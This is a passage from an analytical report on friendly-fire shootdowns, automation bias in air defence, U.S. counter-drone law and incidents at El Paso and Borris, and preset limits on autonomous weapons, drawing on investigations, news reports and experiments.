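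Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lt. Nathan White, the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. This time the system displayed a false ballistic missile track. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby setting had been preventing a launch. When the crew made them ready, the system fired. If this account is right, nobody decided to shoot, and the operators misjudged what their own system would do once the launchers were ready.

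Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after a warning receiver indicated that a hostile radar had locked on, but nobody died. The pilot had trusted a mistaken automatic warning about a friendly battery, much as the crew that shot down the Tornado had trusted one about a friendly aircraft.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, blamed its friendly-fire incidents on "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The Army had trained crews largely through drills against missile attacks. In those drills the software was usually right and crews earned good marks for speed, so they got little practice at questioning the software.

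### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected before a missile destroyed the jet. The other missile passed about 30 m from the second jet. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up and persisting when they think something is wrong.

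The crew had poor sensor data that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing, and that coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the ship fired. An early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The cruiser's IFF failed intermittently and sometimes showed old data. The sailors on duty did not know it was malfunctioning, so they could not have known that a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was not friendly.

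Link 16, the data link that ships and jets use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times (2025). It came back more than two hours before the shots, but had been unreliable for weeks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". The sailors, not the software, therefore judged them hostile, mistaking them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had fired earlier in the night.

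They had several reasons to expect missiles rather than jets. The cruiser had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and many of the sailors in its combat information centre, the room from which the crew fight the ship, did not understand when the aircraft would return and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The watch was also changing over. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Snook's drift also seems to fit this case.

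Investigators quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* concluded that sailors across the group had the information and the time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Early reports had suggested that time pressure might explain the error, and Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide.

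The shots came within about a minute of each other, but stopping took much longer. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had called a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us". According to Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes.

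Investigators mainly blamed the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy relieved the captain of command, but it also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and a senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF fault affected other ships. A more careful captain might well have held fire, but the Navy had also sent the ship to sea with an identification system that failed without the crew knowing.

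### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three U.S. F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew survived. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

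The statement did not specify a weapon. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed people who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, also from unnamed sources, that a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

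There has been no official public confirmation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, a list that includes losses reported in September 2026, still cites only CENTCOM's March statement for the three jets. It is unknown what the Kuwaiti sensors showed, whether the F-15Es were answering IFF queries, or how much time the shooter had.

A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air defence mission should first interrogate an aircraft and then, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at it. Because six people survived, the former pilot also inferred that a small heat-seeking missile had probably hit each jet from behind. This fits the reports about a Kuwaiti fighter, but it is one outsider's guess. If a fighter pilot did shoot down all three jets, the case would resemble the Black Hawk case more than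 the Patriot cases, because a person would have misidentified aircraft that a closer look could have distinguished from drones.

Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. According to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot survived. Slayton says it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. The crash followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. A full investigation is under way.

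Iran's military headquarters blamed another F-16, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash, Mehr retracts claim*, but CENTCOM has not named the type of aircraft responsible. An unnamed American official told CNN that such near misses had been common in the strait because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted by another U.S. aircraft* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced on 6 December that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term describes an error by the shooter, so it may not suit a case like Lt. White's.

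The cases with fuller accounts compare as follows.

| Aircraft lost | What the equipment indicated | What could have corrected it | Time to decide | Checks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | A brief friendly IFF reply, then none | The controllers' earlier contact with the helicopters | About 8 minutes | IFF codes, radio, visual identification |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply | A link to headquarters, or a short wait | About 1 minute | IFF, classification criteria |
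| F/A-18, April 2003 | Ballistic missile | Knowing that "ready" would allow a launch | Unclear | Tracking, launcher status |
| F/A-18, December 2024 | Unknown aircraft, faulty IFF | The flight plan, or a warning that IFF had failed | Enough, according to investigators | IFF, briefing, backup by colleagues |

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

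In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or gives wrong advice. Students monitored accurate gauges in a simple flight simulation, and some also had an aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These figures cover only the moments when the aid failed, so they do not show that people do worse with an aid overall.

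Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the question with a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion, attributed either to an AI system or to a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they made the source sound.

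Reliance on the AI varied with the difficulty of the task, the described competence of the adviser and people's knowledge of AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. A crew who have had a short introduction to a new system may therefore be at more risk of relying on it too much than a crew who have never seen it. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people different amounts of training, so their results cannot show that more training would remove the bias. Their participants were also members of the public who were not under threat of attack.

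Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested trust in AI advice with higher stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, several hundred participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. When shown an image again, they had to recall how it had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which the researchers had generated at random. When this opinion differed from theirs, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell.

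If someone who is right 70% of the time has an adviser who disagrees at random on half the trials, and gives way on two-thirds of those, they end up right about 57% of the time. Giving way that often would help if the adviser were right 95% of the time. Deferring to a machine is a mistake only when the machine is worse than the person at judging the case at hand, and a crew can rarely tell when that is.

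Organisations may matter as much as individual psychology. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (November 2024), Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. They argued that the Army had encouraged its crews to rely on automation, while the Navy had taught its crews to understand the system and keep control of it. A month later, the Gettysburg fired on the Super Hornets. The incident shows that a crew can keep the decision to fire and still rely on faulty equipment for the facts, though one case does not refute the comparison.

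### People as the safeguard or the weak point

Defenders of human control can find support in these cases. The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had doubted the label a little longer. Aboard the Truman, the strike group's lawyer noticed that something was wrong, but nobody acted on it in time. The Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third Super Hornet.

Other cases support the opposite view, that people under pressure are the weak point. The two F-15 pilots in 1994 looked directly at American helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had an early version of Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were watching a fighter descend to attack, but the Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing throughout. Some of the crew misread or misreported correct data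 after coming to expect an attack. An analyst quoted by American Homefront Project (2025) nevertheless used the case as an example of a misleading screen.

Even the Vincennes shootdown does not show that people in general were the problem. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, was following the same airliner and did not consider it a threat. He and the Vincennes's captain had different expectations, and their crews told them different things.

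Letting the software decide alone would have removed the errors that people added, but not those that came from the sensors and classification rules. In the Tornado case, the software would still have fired because it had misclassified the aircraft. The Vincennes might have held fire if its software had required a descending path before launch, though that rule would also let through a climbing attacker. For the Gettysburg, the outcome would have depended on how the crew had set the criteria for unknown tracks.

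A human check can also block correct shots. Suppose software recommends 100 shots, 90 at enemies and 10 at friends. If operators follow wrong advice 65% of the time, as Skitka's students did, they save three or four of the ten friends. If they also wrongly reject 5% of the correct recommendations, four or five enemies get through. Whether the check is worth having depends on what those enemies would hit and whether operators have information that the software lacks. An operator who can call the air base is likely to do better than one who sees only the software's label.

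The cases suggest that people helped, or could have helped, when they knew something that the display did not show and had the time and authority to act on it. The Patriot crew had a minute and no link to headquarters, so their approval added little. The Gettysburg's captain had more information, so the failure there is harder to blame on the machine.

### What the cases cannot show

Accident reports leave out the times a crew saw a wrong label and held fire. The omission makes a large difference to estimates of how often Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. Hawley counted 11 engagements by American batteries, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot radars might have observed friendly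 aircraft millions of times. The two losses come to about one per 20,000 sorties.

Both figures are correct. The first is the risk per flight, which matters to pilots, and the second is how often a decision to fire is wrong, which matters to battery commanders. The second figure is very uncertain. Even if the 11 engagements were a random sample, which they were not, the true share of mistaken ones could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

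The Red Sea figures have the same gap. According to a chart in the investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, but the Navy has not published how often crews considered firing at a friendly aircraft and stopped. If near misses in the Strait of Hormuz have been common, as the unnamed official claimed, investigators could learn more from them than from the one F-16 case.

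Hindsight also affects the inquiries. Investigators know that the track was a friendly jet, so they notice the evidence for this more easily than the crew, who saw it among reports of real missiles. A handful of cases can still show that a particular failure is possible, such as a battery launching because somebody made its launchers ready, but not whether people or software make more mistakes, because nobody compared the two under the same conditions.

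To compare them, armed forces would have to record every track that software or a crew member considered hostile, what the crew did, and what the object turned out to be. To be 95% confident that crews fire wrongly in fewer than one in 1,000 such decisions, analysts would need about 3,000 independent decisions in a row without a mistaken shot. Simulators could supply that many decisions, but crews in a simulator know that no real missile is coming.

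## Shooting down drones in airspace used by civil aircraft

The crews in those cases were working in or near a conflict. In peacetime, a civil authority normally controls domestic airspace, and few unknown drones are attackers. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 m of the Mexican border in the second half of 2024, or about 150 a day, according to the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Cartels routinely use drones there to carry drugs and watch patrols, but as of February 2026 there was no record of a cartel drone attack inside the United States. When attackers are this rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate classifier will be false.

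Defenders can also endanger people they aren't aiming at. Aviation experts quoted in sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) warned that a bullet fired upwards can travel up to 8 km and kill someone when it comes down. A laser beam that misses a drone keeps going and could hit an aircraft. Jamming can disrupt the radios and GPS of passing airliners, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026).

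In the United States, only the FAA can establish restricted or prohibited airspace over a base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025). The FAA has done so over two Navy submarine bases, Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington State. An aircraft entering this airspace alerts the guards, and they have fewer innocent flights to check because most pilots stay out. The Air Force warns that coordinating with local, state and federal agencies can delay a base's response unless commanders plan for it.

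### What section 130i allows

The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (10 U.S.C. 130i) is the main legal authority for defending American bases at home against drones. It lets the Secretary of Defense authorise troops, civilian staff and trained contractors to act against a drone that threatens a covered facility. They may track the drone and intercept its control signals, warn its operator, disrupt or take over its controls, seize it, or use reasonable force to destroy it. The section exempts them from several federal laws, including those against destroying aircraft and intercepting communications.

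A base is a covered facility only if the department selects it through a risk assessment and consults the Secretary of Transportation about the affected airspace. The site must also directly serve one of a list of missions, such as nuclear deterrence or air defence, or be another closed site that the department certifies as critical.

The Secretary of Defense must coordinate with the Secretary of Transportation and the FAA before implementing the section in any way that might affect aviation safety or the use of airspace. The text does not require the FAA's consent and leaves each department's existing powers intact. The FAA therefore appears unable to veto a laser shot but able to close the surrounding airspace even if the Pentagon objects.

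Congress tightened the section in December 2025, as a comparison with an earlier text of the U.S. Code shows. If the Secretary of Transportation reports that the military's methods would harm civil aviation safety, the Secretary of Defense must now consult on reducing the harm. Troops must also give due consideration to identifying or warning the operator before they disable a drone, when this is practicable and would not endanger anyone. The authority expires at the end of 2030.

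The Pentagon loosened its own policy in the same month. Commanders may now act beyond the base's fence and judge a threat from the "totality of circumstances", according to *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense). JIATF-401 is the joint task force that leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. The department's fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, says the policy deliberately avoids overly prescriptive criteria for engaging drones. That gives commanders room for judgement but makes it harder for the FAA to predict when a base will fire.

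### The decision at a base

Small drones fly at about 9 to 20 m/s, according to a JIATF-401 handbook described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. At those speeds, a drone detected 2 km from a hangar could reach it in between 100 seconds and just under four minutes.

| Step | What the base has to settle | Agreement with other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | What is it, and where is it heading? | Beforehand, for the radio frequencies that sensors use |
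| Check authorised flights | Is somebody flying it with permission? | Yes, because other agencies hold much of the flight data |
| Call the FAA | Which aircraft are nearby, and can they move? | Yes |
| Judge the threat | Could it do serious harm, and how soon? | Not for the individual case, though the Pentagon consults the Department of Transportation on what counts as a threat |
| Choose a method | What will stop it with the least danger to others? | Beforehand, if the method could affect aviation |
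| Account for what falls | Where did it land, and whom did it hurt? | Usually, if it lands outside the base |

Detecting a drone may not tell a commander who is flying it or why. In December 2023, personnel at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia saw unidentified drones on and off for 17 days. The Air Force moved F-22 fighters away before officials could determine either.

Checking a drone against authorised flights can show that it has permission to fly, but not that it is hostile. According to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology*, larger drones must broadcast their position and their owner's identity. Smugglers probably won't comply, but neither will some careless hobbyists, so a drone that isn't broadcasting is not necessarily hostile, just as an aircraft that doesn't send an IFF reply in a war is not necessarily an enemy.

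A base with two or three minutes to respond has no time to negotiate with the FAA about whether a laser is safe. The agencies have to agree beforehand where, at what heights and in which directions a base may use each method, so that the call during an incident only has to cover current traffic. UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems* cites an FAA official who told Reuters that the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone measures and might approve some systems for law enforcement within 24 hours. Approval within 24 hours is fast enough for a planned event but too slow for a drone already on its way.

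Under the handbook, defenders judge the threat by the likely operator, the type of drone, how the operator controls it and what it carries. Software may sort the sensor data and flag anything unusual, but people decide what to engage. According to the handbook, automation will probably have more freedom in combat than at home.

The handbook treats destroying a drone as a last resort. Guards can first cover or move whatever the drone was sent to observe. Jamming may make the drone land or turn back, but a drone that follows a stored route or trails a fibre-optic cable may keep flying. Guards who take over the controls can land the drone and keep it as evidence, if their equipment works with that model. Nets also leave a drone to examine, though catching drones with them proved difficult in an October 2025 exercise in Florida. Troops in the same exercise had difficulty hitting drones with rifles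 at night. A laser is more precise than a rifle, but rain and moisture weaken its beam.

A drone still has to fall to the ground after an accurate shot. Without air resistance, a drone disabled at a height of 120 m while flying at 15 m/s would fall for five seconds and land about 75 m further on at roughly 50 m/s. Air resistance would reduce the distance and speed, and wind could shift the landing point. The commander therefore has to consider what is ahead of the drone as well as below it. People can legally claim compensation for injury or lost property.

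### The El Paso closure

In February 2026, the Pentagon let US Customs and Border Protection agents use a military laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, Texas. On the night of 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso for ten days. It lifted the closure less than eight hours later, after airlines had cancelled 14 flights and several medical flights had changed their routes.

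Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government had acted against a cartel drone. But two people familiar with the events said in The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Pentagon had allowed border agents to use a laser. One of them said nobody had coordinated this with the FAA, which closed the airspace to protect airliners.

It is also unclear what the agents fired at. An American official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said they had shot down what now appeared to be a party balloon. A source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) also described a balloon, but the Associated Press reported that the laser had hit nothing.

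Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026) reports that Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon official, told a Senate hearing that section 130i requires coordination with the FAA but not its approval. He said the Pentagon had exchanged technical data with the FAA for more than 14 months and had notified it before the firing. Senator Tim Kaine replied that the notice had reportedly come only minutes beforehand.

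The wording of the law supports Ditlevson on approval. But a few minutes' notice would hardly give controllers time to clear the traffic around a major airport, and the agencies had not settled whether the laser was safe. According to FAA emails seen by The New York Times, an FAA lawyer had warned military and border officials for days that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated tests stopped. The law did not let the FAA veto the tests, so it seems to have closed the airspace to enforce its objection.

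### The border agency's drone

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, some 80 km southeast of El Paso, used a laser to destroy a drone that they considered threatening. It belonged to CBP. Officials told The New York Times that CBP had not informed the Pentagon it was flying a drone there (DroneXL, 2026). Shepardson (2026) dates the shot to 25 February, but DroneXL dates it to 26 February.

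Sources disagree about whether the military coordinated the shot with the FAA beforehand. People quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) said it informed the FAA only afterwards, while a source told DefenseScoop that it had coordinated. In a joint statement, the agencies said the drone was in military airspace, far from populated areas and with no commercial aircraft nearby. The FAA expanded an existing flight restriction, and commercial flights continued normally.

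In April, after demonstrations in New Mexico, the FAA and the Pentagon signed an agreement on using the laser along the border. The FAA (2026) concluded that, with proper controls, the system posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) described the agreement as allowing use under conditions approved in advance, which should reduce the need for emergency closures. But WTOP News' *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not explain the safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether those safeguards would have prevented either February incident.

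Troops began using a laser in the Rio Grande Valley in late August and destroyed 11 drones in ten days. Suspected drone activity there fell by about 75%, according to military figures reported in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026), though officials acknowledged that some operators may simply have changed routes. The figures don't show how many drones the troops identified correctly. Section 130i now requires public reports on whether the military destroyed drones improperly, which should provide some of this information.

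### The September memorandum and its correction

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials must now treat delay as an operational risk. The memorandum calls for a single process to approve tested systems for use on military networks in days or weeks instead of months, and for faster access to radio frequencies.

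Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take about ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed. Officials should give temporary approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must send JIATF-401 a signed explanation. An applicant who gets no answer within 30 days must notify Hegseth's office.

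The memorandum does not change the rules for operational use of counter-drone systems, including use under section 130i, according to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A base may therefore get a laser sooner, but its commander has no broader authority to fire it at a particular drone. The new process could still affect safety indirectly, because an official who doubts a system must justify a refusal in writing and answer for any delay.

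Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that it removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help with legal support and reviews. Components now send completed legal reviews to the department's lawyers through JIATF-401's legal adviser. The instruction to report delays and refusals remains, so the correction changes who handles the paperwork more than how quickly approvals should be given.

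Four days later, the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone systems. The FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems and may restrict airspace if it considers the precautions inadequate. It keeps the power it used at El Paso, but should now be able to raise objections earlier. The departments did not publish the text of the agreement.

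### The 43 shots at Borris

On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at what they took to be a drone over the Borris training area in western Denmark. Unexplained drone sightings had put the country on alert. According to sUAS News, the Danish Defence Command concluded that the soldiers fired at 8:20 p.m., about ten minutes after a commercial flight passed. The chief of defence denied that the soldiers had fired at a crewed aircraft.

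The broadcaster TV2 challenged this timeline in June 2026. A resident had sent a message at 8:09 saying that soldiers had just shot at a plane, and another witness said he had called the police at 8:15 about gunfire and a suspected drone. According to flight data, a Widerøe Dash 8-400 airliner was directly over the camp at 2,800 m between 8:06 and 8:07.

The message is strong evidence that somebody fired before 8:20, because it has a time stamp and its sender could not have known that the timing would matter. It is weaker evidence about the target, because the sender and his wife saw an object with flashing lights shortly before they heard the shots but could not see where the soldiers were aiming.

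In the dark, it would be easy to mistake an airliner for a drone. From directly below, a Dash 8-400 with a wingspan of 28 m at a height of 2,800 m looks as wide as a 1 m drone at 100 m. At 130 m/s, it also seems to cross the sky as fast as that drone would at about 5 m/s. The airliner may have been out of range of the soldiers' weapons, but they could not have relied on this if they thought it was a nearby drone. The defence minister asked the Defence Command to review TV2's evidence, and as of July 2026 the police were investigating.

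### Delay, wrong shots and shared flight data

Waiting would probably have done little harm at El Paso, where the object may have been a balloon, or at Fort Hancock. But the soldiers could not have known that, and some drones in the United States may be deadly. An FBI official told DefenseScoop that the government was preparing for drones carrying explosives or biological or chemical agents. In the summer of 2026, the FBI arrested five men accused of planning to use explosive drones around a White House event.

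As in war, how much evidence a commander needs before shooting depends on how much harm a wrong shot could do and how much harm waiting could do. If a drone is hovering over a base with a camera, waiting another ten minutes may let its operator take more pictures, but it also gives guards time to find the operator. If a drone is diving towards a crowd, even ten seconds may be too long to wait. Somebody disrupted the fighter base at Langley for more than two weeks, which suggests that too much caution can also do harm, but a wrong shot near an airport could kill everyone on an airliner.

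Automatic sharing of flight data would reduce some of these risks without adding delays. At El Paso, a live feed of air traffic could have stopped the laser from firing when an aircraft was near the beam, which might have eased the FAA's concerns. It would not have identified a balloon, because balloons do not transmit their position or file a flight plan. The FAA and the Pentagon had also exchanged technical data for over a year and still disagreed about the weapon, so more data alone might not have prevented the closure.

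Whether flight data would have prevented the shooting at Borris depends on which account is right. If the soldiers fired at the airliner, a screen showing its position and height would probably have stopped them, provided somebody looked at it. If they fired at an unknown object after the airliner had passed, the data would only have ruled out one explanation of what the object was.

Data sharing would most likely have saved the drone at Fort Hancock, since CBP knew where it was flying and the soldiers only needed to see it marked as friendly. The Pentagon's December 2025 policy had already authorised sharing drone tracks with the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, but this did not ensure that CBP's flight appeared on the soldiers' screens. The November agreement also provides for data sharing, but MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone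 Technology, Aviation Safety* describes this as a way to determine whether counter-drone systems are safe to use, and does not mention a live feed of the agencies' own drones.

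## Letting weapons choose targets within limits of place and time

In the cases so far, somebody usually had to judge one object at a time, such as a radar track, a returning jet or a drone near a border. A commander can also decide beforehand what a weapon may attack and let it find the targets itself. The commander then uses judgement to set the weapon's limits, and may never see what it hits.

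### What a commander decides before launch

Suppose an enemy's rocket launchers fire from a forest 30 km away and drive off before anyone can aim at them. Jamming makes a steady video link unlikely. The commander could send four loitering munitions that compare camera images with stored examples of the launcher and attack when they find a match. The commander would need to set at least five limits.

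| Limit | Example | What the commander has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Tracked rocket launchers only | Which civilian or friendly vehicles look similar |
| Area | A block of forest 5 km by 8 km | Who else is likely to be there |
| Time | 28 minutes from arrival | How long the information about the forest will stay accurate |
| Number of weapons | Four, with one warhead each | How much harm they could do if all of them went wrong |
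| Conditions for stopping | Time runs out, or the weapon's position becomes too uncertain | Where the weapon should then go, and whom it could hurt there |

If one limit fails, the others can still reduce the harm. If the software mistakes a tractor for a launcher, the area limit still protects every tractor outside the forest, as long as the weapon's navigation is accurate. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. When jamming over the forest prevents it from reaching an operator, it must stop.

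Commanders can add conditions about what surrounds a target. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) suggests that loitering munitions over an enemy supply route might attack only if they find three or more vehicles together, or a bulk fuel carrier. But families fleeing a town may also drive in groups of three or more vehicles, so the first condition is safe only on a road that civilians have stopped using.

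CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine, shows how much the choice of place matters. It sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, rates the risk of a wrong attack as extremely low. The mine ignored surface ships, there was nothing civilian at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

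The other weapon, LOCAAS, was a small flying munition meant to hunt for missile launchers on land. It could fly about 110 km, search an area of 160 km² and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of an unintended engagement was too high, especially with a larger search area or longer duration. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to jam.

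### Preset rules on Aegis warships

The Navy has delegated attacks in this way since the 1980s on ships with the Aegis combat system. It calls the preset rules "doctrine". *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, an American specification for warship manuals, describes people entering doctrine into a ship's combat system to select and adjust automatic reactions. The actual Aegis rules are secret, but a made-up rule might allow a launch at any track that approaches from the north-east, below 100 m and faster than 600 m/s, once it is within 40 km.

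Such rules exist because attacks can be fast. A missile flying at 1 km/s just above the waves may not come over the ship's horizon until it is 30 km away, 30 seconds before impact. Aegis can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). NAVSEA, the command that develops the Navy's ships and their systems, says that Aegis automates critical tasks when there are only seconds to act.

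Under the invented rule, the Gettysburg would not have fired on the Super Hornets, because jets returning to a carrier fly much slower than 600 m/s. But many anti-ship cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, so the rule would exclude them too. If the captain lowers the threshold to 200 m/s, the rule covers these missiles and the height limit still excludes airliners, but the rule also covers any friendly jet that comes in low and fast from the north-east. The captain then has to add other criteria or keep a person in the decision. The right choice depends on who is flying nearby that day, which the captain can find out before any missile appears.

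Leaving the automatic rules switched off carries a risk too. In *Trust in the Machine*, the American naval officer Montgomery (2019) imagines a destroyer passing a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. As is usual in peacetime, the crew have set Aegis to require an operator's permission before firing. By the time the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship. Montgomery uses this fictional story to argue that policymakers assume crews have more time than they do. But Montgomery concedes that an accidental launch in those waters could also raise the risk of war.

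Aegis is a favourable case for delegation because the ship has its own sensors and a large crew, and the incoming missiles have nobody aboard. Work adds that Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. A loitering munition over a distant forest has no crew nearby to take back control, and more of the objects below it could be mistaken for a target.

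### Why approving each attack is difficult in Ukraine

Michael Carey, the president of the American Society for AI, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approving every attack requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. The institute, a centre at West Point, studies the law of war. Carey argues that the fighting in Ukraine has undermined all three requirements.

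Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones make over 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 km of either side of the front line. Jamming in that area routinely cuts the link between drone and operator.

Operators can also lose links when no one is jamming them. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite, so the link may fail in the last seconds of the dive. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this problem in a Business Insider interview relayed by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg.

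Jamming and operator fatigue need different remedies. A fibre-optic cable keeps the link open despite jamming, as Carey acknowledges, but does not help a tired operator pay attention. More operators would help with fatigue, but Ukraine is short of people. Zhluktenko's army sees autonomy partly as a way for each operator to make fewer decisions and perhaps control several drones at once.

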